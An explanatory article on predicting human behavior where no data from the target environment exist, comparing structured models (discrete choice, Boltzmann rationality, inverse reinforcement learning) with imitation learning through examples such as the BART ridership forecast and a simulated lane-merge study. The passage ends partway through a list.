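# Predicting human behavior in environments where no human data exist

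## Predicting people where nobody has been observed

Engineers, economists and psychologists often need to predict what people will do in a place, task or game where nobody has yet observed them. A household robot has to predict how a resident will move around a kitchen that is new to it, and a transport planner has to predict how many commuters will use a railway that does not exist yet. Researchers collect human data in a source environment and need predictions for a new one, called the target environment. They can take two broad approaches. A structured model includes a theory of how people decide, for example that they pursue goals by planning, and has few parameters to fit to data. Imitation learning trains a flexible model, usually a neural network, to reproduce recorded human actions. Both approaches need some inductive bias, an assumption that determines how the model generalizes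 beyond its data, but they differ in how much of it the researcher specifies in advance.

### A forecast for a railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would ride Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric rail system that the San Francisco region was building. His project was an early test of the structured approach. Planners then relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and make the flow of travelers between two zones proportional to their size and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that it was hard to get relevant answers from such models about a new rail line or a rerouted bus. He proposed to model the choices of individual travelers instead. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the 1973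 group again in 1975, when the trains were running.

Train (1977), a member of the project, gives the details in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*. The team knew how 771 workers got to their jobs before BART: 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. Train used these choices to estimate 22 coefficients, which weigh factors such as the cost of the trip relative to the worker's wage, minutes in a vehicle, minutes on foot, waiting time at transfers and the number of cars per driver in the household. A minute of walking counted about 2.7 times as heavily against an option as a minute aboard a bus.

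Nobody in the sample had commuted by BART, but a BART trip has a cost, a travel time, a walk and a wait, like any other way of getting to work. The team could compute these for each commuter and apply the weights it had already learned from cars and buses. It added BART to the model as three options, one each for reaching the station on foot, by bus and by car. Each option in the model also has a constant that stands for whatever the survey did not measure, such as comfort or the risk of crime. The sample had no BART trips from which to estimate these constants, so Train borrowed them from the buses. Driving to BART got the constant for driving to a bus, and the other two options got the constant for walking to a bus.

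The official forecast in 1973 gave BART about 15% of work trips. McFadden reports that he forecast 6.3% and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. Train's results are less favorable, and McFadden's figures match, to the decimal, a comparison that Train made after removing one of the three BART options from the model.

| Share of work trips (%) | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, no walking to BART | Actual, same exclusion |
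|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With every option left in, the model predicted a 12.3% share for BART, closer to the official forecast than to the outcome. The excess came entirely from people expected to walk to the station. The model predicted that they would be 7.5% of commuters, but they were only 0.6% of the follow-up sample, or four people. The model predicted too few riders for the other two BART options combined, 4.8% against 6.1%. Train knew that walking to BART was the faulty option only because he had the follow-up sample. So the match between 6.3% and 6.2% is good evidence that the weights for time and money carried over to a new kind of transport, but much weaker evidence that the team could have predicted the right number in advance.

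To find out why the forecast for walking to BART was wrong, Train re-estimated the model on commuters who had BART available. The constant for walking to BART was well below the one he had borrowed, so something the survey had not measured put people off. Many stations sat among parking lots, so he also checked whether people minded a minute's walk to a BART station more than a minute's walk to a bus stop, and found no significant difference. He tentatively traced the remaining errors, too few predicted solo drivers and too many predicted bus riders, to bad inputs. The computer description of the 1975 bus network came from a plan for 1980, and the team deleted the bus lines that did not exist yet without lengthening the walks to the lines that remained. McFadden concedes that the project was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons".

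Other forecasts of this kind were also failing. In 1989, Don Pickrell compared forecast and actual ridership for ten federally funded American rail projects and found that the forecasts were, on average, far too high, according to Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit*.

### One formula in economics and robotics

For each commuter, Train's model multiplies the attributes of an option by their weights and adds them up into a single value $V_i$. The multinomial logit formula then turns the values into probabilities:

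$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

The sum runs over all the options open to that commuter. Adding a railway adds terms to the sum but doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of, say, driving and taking the bus. This property, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, allowed Train to insert an option that was absent from the data.

Researchers in robotics and AI write almost the same thing and call it Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions exponentially more often:

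$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. The two formulas are the same when $V = \beta Q$, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists multinomial logit as another name for the distribution. McFadden drew on the work of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, and *LESS is More* (2020) traces Boltzmann rationality to Luce's axiom of choice.

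Suppose a person chooses between two actions, worth 1 and 0, and $\beta = 2$. The probability of choosing the better action is then $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 7.39/8.39$, or about 88%. At $\beta = 0$ both actions are equally likely. At $\beta = 5$ the better action's probability is more than 99%, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this one parameter therefore covers everything from random to optimal behavior. McFadden derived his probabilities from differences in taste across a population, so each commuter may be choosing deliberately. In robotics, the randomness more often represents one person's lapses.

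A commute is a single choice, but crossing a room or driving through a roundabout takes many, and the value of each action depends on what it makes possible later. This calls for three more terms. A reward is a number that expresses how much the person wants a given state of affairs or action. Planning means working out, from a description of how the environment responds, which actions lead to the most reward in total. A policy is a rule that gives, for every situation, the probability of each action. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, write the model for whole sequences, where $\tau$ is a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, $R$ is the reward, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less:

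$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

They also show how the formula can fail when people act out of habit. Suppose a person can walk to work by route A, B or C, with rewards 4, 5 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives B a probability of 72%. If the person takes route A four days in a row, the formula still gives B 72% on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assumes that people choose a whole policy and stick to it, which raises the prediction for A to 73%.

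Similar options cause a different problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the bus, and the bus company then paints half of its blue buses red. If the two colors are listed as separate options, the formula gives driving, red buses and blue buses a third each, even though the color doesn't matter to the commuter. This problem is serious for predicting movement, because a path across a room has countless near-copies. It also seemed a likely cause of the error in the BART forecast, since BART's three options resembled one another and the buses. Train tried two models without the independence property, but they still overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original. The property therefore explained at most part of the error.

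### Inferring goals and copying actions

In a game, the reward may simply be the score. On a road it is less obvious, so researchers have to estimate it. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward under which a person's recorded actions would be a sensible plan, though several rewards often fit equally well. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a simulated driving study, models the driver's reward as a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, harsh acceleration or steering, and leaving the road. The algorithm estimates the five weights from recorded driving. To predict the driver somewhere else, the researchers keep the weights, put in the new road and car positions, and compute a new plan.

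Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model on records of the situations people were in and what they did. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the method as a direct mapping from states to actions without an explicit model of the reward. Training typically minimizes the negative log-likelihood, a prediction error that is lower when the model gives higher probability to what people did. The flexible model in Swamy and colleagues' study is a neural network with three layers of 128 units and more than 32,000 adjustable numbers, compared with five in the structured model of the same driver. The network can represent habits and quirks that no weighting of the five features would produce, but it has to learn from examples that the driver wants to avoid a crash.

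### How small errors grow

A copied policy also produces its own covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use, when it acts or drives a simulation forward. If a cloned driver steers slightly wrong, the car ends up somewhere that human drivers rarely went. The training data contain few examples from there, so the next error becomes more likely.

The growth is easy to compute in a pessimistic case. Suppose the model errs with probability $e$ at each step while in familiar situations, and after one error it errs at every remaining step. An error at step $t$ out of $T$ then spoils about $T - t$ further steps. Summing $e(T - t)$ over all steps gives roughly $eT^2/2$. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the model would make 0.1 errors on average if errors were independent, and about five if they compound. Over 200 steps, compounding gives about 19, so doubling the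 length nearly quadruples the number of errors.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps, $T$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as $eT^2$ and note that the loss does grow that fast on some problems. Their method, DAgger, lets the learned policy act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. If an expert could recover from any single error with a small fixed additional loss, the loss under DAgger grows only in proportion to $T$. DAgger usually can't be used to predict people in a new environment, because it needs a person to respond in the situations where no human data exist.

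Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid quadratic growth in error if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and one rule covers all time steps. They also prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable without further conditions if the expert acts partly at random, as people do in most models. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that errors can compound exponentially in steering and other continuous control, and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this.

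All of these results apply to a policy that runs in the same environment where the experts gave their demonstrations. In a new target environment, the inputs may be out-of-distribution, meaning systematically different from the training data, from the first step. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies this harder case, where the environment's response to actions may change arbitrarily. Its guarantees require human demonstrations from the source environment, recordings from the target environment without the expert's actions, and a learner that can abstain where it cannot establish that its choice is reliable. A traffic simulator cannot abstain, because its drivers have to do something at every step.

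A structured model can also drift if its simulated people reach situations where the theory is wrong. But if its reward favors the middle of the lane, planning steers a simulated driver back there without an example of how to do it.

### What can be new about an environment

"No human data" usually means no human data from the target environment. McFadden, for example, had plenty of data on Bay Area commuters but none on BART riders. Prediction without any human data is possible but rare. If the reward is known, Laidlaw and Dragan can compute their model before they observe anyone. Even then, the predictor needs a description of the target environment, because planning requires a map, rules or a timetable. Errors in that description can cause trouble, as they did for Train with the bus network.

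It therefore matters which part of the situation has changed. Four kinds of novelty recur in the research, often mixed together:

- A new layout, such as an unfamiliar roundabout or floor plan, changes the available paths while people want what they wanted before. This is the best case for keeping the reward and planning again. BART comes close to it, since the same commuters had the same jobs to get to and a new way of getting there.
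- A new task changes what people are trying to achieve. A reward estimated on the old task may then be useless, and the researcher has to supply the new one. What can still carry over is the assumption that people plan, and perhaps the value of $\beta$.
- New people may have other tastes, skills or customs in a setting that is otherwise identical. Planning again does not help if the weights themselves are wrong for them.
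- New behavior by others forces people to respond to something they have not met before, such as a robot car that cuts in more boldly than human drivers do. A prediction then needs a theory of how people react to one another, or data in which they did.

The distinction matters when comparing methods, because a single score for "generalization" can hide differences between them. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) took models of how people value gambles and tested them on groups of subjects whose data had not been used to fit them. When all the groups had faced the same gambles, economic models and machine learning transferred about equally well. When the gambles also differed between groups, the machine learning methods became less reliable.

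### Theory or more data

The argument for theory is that goals are more stable than actions. A driver who wants to get home without a crash still wants that on a road she has never seen, even if she has to steer differently there. A model with few parameters needs little data, and planning yields a prediction for any environment we can describe. Laidlaw and Dragan write that models which learn a simple reward tend to transfer more easily than copied policies. Andrews and colleagues report that some economists similarly expect structured models to capture regularities that hold in many settings.

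The argument for relying on data is that the theories are known to be wrong. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes how, from the 1970s on, psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented the ways in which people violate the axioms of rational choice. A structured model built on a wrong theory carries the error into every new environment, and its few parameters leave little room to correct it, however much data arrives. On this view, a cloned model that fails in a new environment has usually been trained on too few environments. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends looking for the causes of failed imitation in data coverage, training choices and the shift at deployment, rather than in supervised learning itself. Its subject is robots that copy demonstrations, but the argument applies equally to models that predict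 people. If the training data include enough varied roads, kitchens or gambles, a nominally new one lies between familiar ones, and the model needs no theory to handle it.

The two sides can agree on much of this, and many systems combine their approaches, for instance by training a neural network on choices while building in findings from psychology. They disagree about how far the target lies outside the data and how wrong the theory is there. A good fit to the source environment doesn't settle either question. In *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model*, accounting for the overlap between routes improved the fit in the base period without clearly improving the predictions. Making all modes of transport share the same weights, a simplification that helps when extending a model to a new mode, made the predictions much worse.

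Both sides could cite BART. A simple theory, with weights estimated on people who had only cars and buses, came close to predicting how many people would drive or take a bus to the station. The number who would walk there depended on something that the theory had no term for and the Bay Area survey could not reveal, though a survey of rail commuters in another city might have.

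## Why inferred goals may carry over to a new environment, and when they do not

Train's weights carried over from buses to trains, presumably because commuters disliked waiting for a train about as much as waiting for a bus. The case for structured models assumes that goals stay the same in this way, so a predictor can use them to work out a new plan when the surroundings change. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a reward is usually much shorter to describe than a policy. For example, "get to work quickly" is shorter than a list of turns, and it still applies when a commuter moves to another city and the list no longer works.

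Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in simulation, with trained agents in place of human demonstrators. In one task, a four-legged "ant" ran forward, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The policy learned by imitation no longer moved the ant forward and scored −58.8. When they instead inferred a reward from the demonstrations and trained a new policy on it, the ant turned around and crawled with its hind legs. This policy scored 130.3, well below the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

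The inferred reward also had to be of the right kind. In a second task, an agent had to get around a wall in a maze, and the researchers then moved the opening from the left side to the right. Some of the inferred rewards led the agent along the old path, which was now blocked. These rewards were among many that explained the original behavior well.

### Two rewards for one commute

Suppose a commuter can drive to work by three routes and takes the main road every day. She may want a short trip, or she may dislike side streets. A reward function for the first goal subtracts one point per minute of driving, and one for the second subtracts one point per minute on side streets.

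| Route | Minutes | Minutes on side streets | Reward if she minds travel time | Reward if she minds side streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Back way | 25 | 20 | −25 | −20 |
| Ring road | 40 | 5 | −40 | −5 |

The main road is best under both rewards. Under the first, the back way scores 5 points lower than the main road and the ring road 20 points lower; under the second, these gaps are swapped. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with $\beta = 1$ therefore takes the main road with probability 99.3% under either reward, so main-road commutes fit both rewards equally well, however many we record. If the city then closes the main road, the commuter takes the back way with probability above 99.99% under the first reward, and the ring road with the same probability under the second.

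Her lapses would show whether she minds time or side streets. Under both models, she strays from the main road about once in 150 trips, nearly always to the back way if she minds time and nearly always to the ring road if she minds side streets. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, prove a general version of this for economic models in which people make a series of choices. A researcher who knows exactly how often people choose each option can predict what they will do after one option disappears or a payoff changes by a known amount, even without knowing their payoffs (given the right assumptions about discounting and the randomness in their choices). If the change affects what the actions lead to, the researcher generally can't predict their choices without justifying further restrictions on the payoffs.

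Their example from American farming shows that a model can forecast the effect of one change correctly and still fail on another. Field owners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching land between uses costs money. One version of the model set some of these switching costs to zero, as earlier work had done because better information was lacking. Another version estimated them from resale prices of farmland. Both predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertilizer tax. Checking the two versions on crop returns alone would have given no reason to prefer either.

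Several rewards can fit the same observed behavior. If the only requirement is that the behavior be optimal, even a constant reward fits, because it makes all behavior equally good, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that many methods take any reward that fits and often fail to generalize, while others guard against the worst case and can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with an average over a bounded set of the rewards that fit. Averaging just the two rewards in the commuter example gives both the back way and the ring road −22.5, so the prediction is an even split. This is a weak forecast, but it reflects what the data can support. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis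 for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, similarly compute a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one.

Restricting the reward to a few features, such as the five Swamy and colleagues use, also reduces the ambiguity. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues find that such restrictions, if correct, make many more forecasts possible.

### Rewards that depend on the old roads

More data on lapses would not remove every ambiguity. Reward shaping changes a reward without changing which behavior is best. Fu and colleagues use a result from 1999 that gives its general form:

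$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, and $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. With $\gamma = 1$, the additions along a route cancel because each place's $\Phi$ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Only the terms for the start and the destination remain, and those are the same for every route.

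Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left to a bridge or right to a tunnel, each five minutes away. The office is ten minutes beyond the bridge and twenty beyond the tunnel. If the reward is −1 per minute, the left route totals −15 and the right route −25. Let $\Phi$ be the best total reward the driver can still get from each place: −15 at the junction, −10 at the bridge, −20 at the tunnel and 0 at the office. The shaped reward for the left turn is $-5 - 10 + 15 = 0$, and for the right turn it is $-5 - 20 + 15 = -10$. For the rest of the trip it is 0 on either route. Left is still better by 10, but the whole difference now comes from the turn.

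Roadworks then cross the two approaches, so that a left turn leads to the tunnel and a right turn to the bridge. A planner with the true reward switches to turning right. A planner that still assigns 0 to turning left and −10 to turning right keeps turning left, so it predicts a 25-minute trip when the driver would choose the 15-minute one. The shaped reward included the consequences of each turn on the old roads, so it was little better than a copied policy. Some of the inferred rewards in Fu and colleagues' maze failed in this way.

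Their remedy is to let the inferred reward depend only on the state and not on the action. They prove that a state-only reward that explains the behavior will transfer to any dynamics, meaning any rule for what actions lead to, if the true reward is also state-only and the states of the environment connect in a suitable way. They also prove that no other kind of reward transfers to all dynamics. This is a strong assumption to make about people, since a driver who dislikes braking hard, for example, cares about the action as well as the state. The restriction can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task with no change in dynamics, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8.

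### Preferences and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose the best action, perhaps with random lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy. For any reward, some planner produces that policy, such as one that returns it for every reward, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward.

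The usual way to choose among explanations of the same behavior is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't help. Two of the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless, and that the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes. A realistic explanation takes a longer program because it has to quantify biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay. Reversing both the planner and the reward in an explanation also gives another of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite. Observing the person in more environments may not resolve this, so the observer has to make assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts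 as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions.

The result is a more serious problem for a machine that is supposed to serve people's preferences than for one that only predicts their behavior. Suppose one commuter wants short trips, and another wants long trips but plans so badly that she always picks the shortest. They drive the same way on every map, so a forecaster doesn't have to tell them apart. The reward for "whatever the policy prescribes" is a problem for forecasters too. It is equivalent to a copied policy, so it doesn't help predict what a commuter will do on a street where nobody has observed them.

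Forecasters need to distinguish preferences from mistakes when the new environment changes which mistakes people make. Someone who doesn't take a back road because she has never heard of it may start using it once she gets a navigation app, but someone who doesn't take it because she dislikes it will not.

Steinhardt and Evans's essay on inverse reinforcement learning with misspecified models discusses errors about a person's available actions, information and long-term plans. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a model that assumes he knew the opening hours will infer that he likes walks rather than coffee. It will then mispredict his behavior wherever the cafe is open.

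They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A rational person would do it on the first day or never. After Alice had waited six days, a model that allowed only for random lapses assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it, the model's estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model, which allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

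Errors like these can be very hard to detect in the source environment. If a person does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100, a model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. If she then moves to a job where the boring work leads nowhere, the model will predict that she keeps doing it. Steinhardt and Evans concede that theories of underlying causes have fallen short before. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, yet language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models with trees built in.

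One response is to include the suspected limits on rationality in the model as parameters. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, do this for a person who tries to maximize a utility $u$ under three kinds of constraint. In slightly simplified notation, the person maximizes

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big] - c_1 D_{\text{action}} - c_2 D_{\text{model}} - c_3 D_{\text{belief}}$$

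The $D$ terms measure how far the person departs from a default in, respectively, how she acts, how she thinks the environment works, and how she updates her beliefs about its current state. A large $c_1$ describes someone who rarely departs from habit, and a large $c_3$ someone who is slow to take in surprising evidence. The researcher fixes some of the parameters and infers the rest from behavior. Standard inverse reinforcement learning is a special case that infers the utility and leaves out most of the limits. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the fixed parameters are assumptions that behavior cannot confirm, but the framework makes these assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them.

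### Whether an imitator can learn the goal

A flexible model trained to imitate people may learn more than the table of responses that the argument for inferring goals assumes. In a new environment, working out what a person would do seems about as hard as planning which actions would bring a reward, and a network could use the same internal computations for both. To imitate a strong chess player in positions that have never come up before, for instance, a model needs something equivalent to planning. On this view, imitation is not inherently at a disadvantage in new environments.

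Two studies of the same navigation models give this reply some support. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next turn on trips through Manhattan. A program generated the turns, so the models were imitating algorithms, not drivers. The model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions on 99% of trips. Replacing 1% of the turns with random legal ones reduced this to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. A model trained on random wandering still gave valid directions on 97% of trips with half of the turns replaced. Its training data covered much more varied situations, but it was also a larger network and had about 30 times as many trips to learn from.

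Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct a street map from the wandering model's directions. The map contained impossible streets, so they concluded that the model had not learned the layout of Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal activity and found that it had learned the layout. They could read off the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of the intersections the model represented. They also found a "goal compass", a signal that tracked the direction of the destination and favored turns that way. When they removed this signal, the model still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

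A network trained only to predict the next turn contained both a map and something like a goal. Its errors came from failing to track its position, especially late in trips when the destination was still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test data. The test also stayed within Manhattan. In a new city, the network would have had to learn a new map, whereas a planner could take one as an input.

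### Brake lights and other correlates

The commuter problem is worse for flexible models, because they can fit the same data in many more ways. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, explain that a model may learn an easy correlate that gets most examples right. For example, it might learn to predict braking only once a car's brake lights are on, without learning what makes drivers brake. A planner that penalizes collisions can predict the braking before the lights come on. Sun and colleagues also criticize planners, because their lists of what people care about are inevitably incomplete. A planner may treat all collisions alike, for instance, although drivers are more sensitive to those in front than to those at the side.

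De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, show that extra information can make an imitator worse. They give the hypothetical example of a model trained to copy a human driver from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the brake is pressed. Because the light reliably indicates braking in the recordings, the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model never brakes. They produced the same effect in the video game Pong by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. A model trained with this display matched held-out demonstrations better than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played the game.

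They also cite driving results from a realistic video game, where one model received the car's recent path and an otherwise identical model did not:

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out human driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A researcher who chose between the two by their fit to human data would have picked the worse driver.

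To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues change what the model relies on, then either ask the expert what to do or run the resulting policies and compare their rewards. Neither method is much use for predicting human behavior in an environment where no one can be asked and no reward can be measured. Varied source data can help if it includes situations in which the correlate and the cause do not occur together.

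The problem persists in current robot models, and Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They studied a small network that learns from human takeovers to correct a robot's existing policy. If the network receives the policy's proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action, and then has to learn the whole task from a few corrections. They prove that more data does not remove this shortcut, but withholding the input does. With two hours of human data, their robot's success rate at plugging in a connector rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. However, the fix is specific to corrections of this kind, and they report that, apart from repeatedly asking an expert, no remedy for one form of the problem has been shown to work for another.

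## A simulated lane merge that requires influencing another driver

A network that copies drivers can learn the wrong cue, such as a brake light, even when its data include plenty of braking. Another problem arises when the data barely contain the behavior it has to predict. Suppose a robot car needs to merge just ahead of a human driver, who will make room only if the robot starts to move in. Recordings in which the robot stayed in its own lane show the human driving on as before. Swamy and colleagues simulated this situation in a study first posted in 2019 and later revised. The study was an early controlled comparison of a structured model, which they call a "theory of mind", with neural networks that are small by current standards.

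### The driver and the competing methods

The simulated driver's reward has five weighted features, such as forward progress and closeness to the robot car. The penalty for closeness is a bell curve that peaks at the robot's position. At every time step, the driver receives the robot's plan, works out its own best five steps in response, takes the first one and plans again. If $u_R$ stands for the robot's planned actions, $u_H$ for the driver's, and $R_H$ for the driver's total reward over the five steps, the response is

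$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H)$$

Real drivers cannot read another car's plan, and Swamy and colleagues call this assumption very strong. It avoids an infinite regress in which each driver reasons about what the other one expects. The robot then looks for the plan that earns it the most reward $R_R$, given a prediction $\hat u_H$ of how the driver will respond:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R(u_R, \hat u_H(u_R))$$

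The methods differ in how they obtain the prediction, or in whether they make one at all:

- The structured model computes the driver's response from the first equation and estimates the weights in $R_H$ by inverse reinforcement learning. In the first test, it had the same features and the same way of planning as the simulated driver, so only the weights were unknown.
- A neural network maps the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan directly to the driver's actions. One version learned from prior recordings, in which the robot drove near the driver at constant speed. Another learned from the robot's own attempts while it planned with the network. A third learned from idealized exploration, meaning data from a robot that planned with the driver's true responses.
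- A model-free learner doesn't predict the driver. It learns by trial and error which actions earn the robot reward.

With the structured model, the robot merged ahead of the driver even before the model had any data on the two cars together. With the networks trained on prior recordings and on the robot's own attempts, the robot let the driver pass, and more data did not improve the networks. With idealized exploration, the network reached the structured model's reward using about ten times as much data, although according to the paper this robot also waited, on average, for the driver to pass. Idealized exploration is not possible in practice because it requires already knowing the driver's true responses, which the network is supposed to learn. The model-free learner used several orders of magnitude more data than the others and never came close to the structured model's reward.

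### Why the network kept waiting

Both the structured model and the network started from recordings of the driver alone on the road, and at that point their predictions were very similar. They differed in how the prediction changed when the robot's plan changed. The planner improves a plan through small adjustments, so it relies on the slope of the robot's reward:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H}{\partial u_R}$$

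The first term is the direct effect of the robot's actions, such as getting closer to the driver. The second is their indirect effect, through the driver's response. For the network, $\partial u_H/\partial u_R$ was close to zero, because nothing in its data linked the driver's actions to the robot's. The planner therefore treated the driver as an obstacle on a fixed course, so merging ahead looked like a near-collision and merging behind looked better.

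The prior recordings contained only mild influence. The usual remedy for covariate shift is to collect data while the learner acts, and Swamy and colleagues were surprised that this failed too. The network predicted that the driver would not make room, so the robot waited. A driver passing a waiting robot has no reason to slow down, so the new recordings matched the network's prediction, and retraining produced another robot that waited. The network could be accurate in every situation the robot brought about and still be wrong about how the driver would respond if the robot tried to merge.

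Swamy and colleagues suggest either exploring better or adding recordings of people interacting with each other in relevant ways. Exploration is easy in a simulator, but on a real road it would mean cutting in front of someone to find out whether they brake.

### From mild to strong influence

The structured model could avoid this problem because its collision term links weak reactions at a distance to strong reactions up close. Suppose the driver's collision penalty is $10e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the gap in car lengths, and braking reduces progress by one point but adds one car length to the gap.

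| Gap | Penalty without braking | Penalty with braking | Points saved by braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 car lengths | 0.11 | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| 1 car length | 6.07 | 1.35 | 4.71 |

Braking is clearly worth a point at one car length, but not at three. Drivers can also ease off slightly, and seeing them do so at three car lengths is enough to estimate the weight of 10. The planner can then compute what the driver would do at one car length, even if no recording shows it. The network could learn the same slight reaction, but nothing in its design makes the predicted reaction grow as the gap closes.

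This works only if the assumed curve has the right shape. If the researcher instead assumes a bell curve twice as wide, $we^{-d^2/8}$, $w$ has to be about 1.4 to produce the same slope at three car lengths. Braking at one car length then saves only 0.38 points, so the model predicts that the driver will not brake. Both curves fit recordings made at around three car lengths almost equally well, so the prediction depends on which one the researcher chose. In the first test, Swamy and colleagues' curve was correct because of how the test was set up.

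The structured model's behavior also depended on its starting weight for closeness to other cars. Recordings of a driver alone on the road contain no information about how much the driver minds being close to another car, but this weight happened to be nonzero after the first stage of training. Swamy and colleagues concede that with a different starting weight, and with recordings in which no driver influenced another, the structured model would have waited as the networks did. Collecting its own data might not have helped either.

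An agent can also learn a new form of influence from recordings of people, without a theory like the one used for the driver. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) studied Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used recordings of pairs of people to estimate how much reward each action leads to, without a simulator or further trials. In one new task, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The trained agent put a plate on the counter near its partner, who dropped an onion and used the plate to serve the soup. No one in the recordings had done this on purpose, but some players had left plates on counters, and others had picked up plates that were close by. Across sessions with ten people, the agent earned more than agents trained to imitate the recorded players.

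Hong and colleagues' data included the human reaction that the strategy depended on, though not the strategy itself. The lane-merge data lacked the human reaction needed for the merge. A flexible model may therefore be able to generate new ways of influencing people, provided that its data include their reactions to the individual steps.

### Drivers who do not fit the theory

Because the first test favored the structured model, Swamy and colleagues then altered the simulated driver in eight ways without telling the model. Three of the alterations changed how the driver perceived the road or planned:

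- One driver could not see cars in its blind spots.
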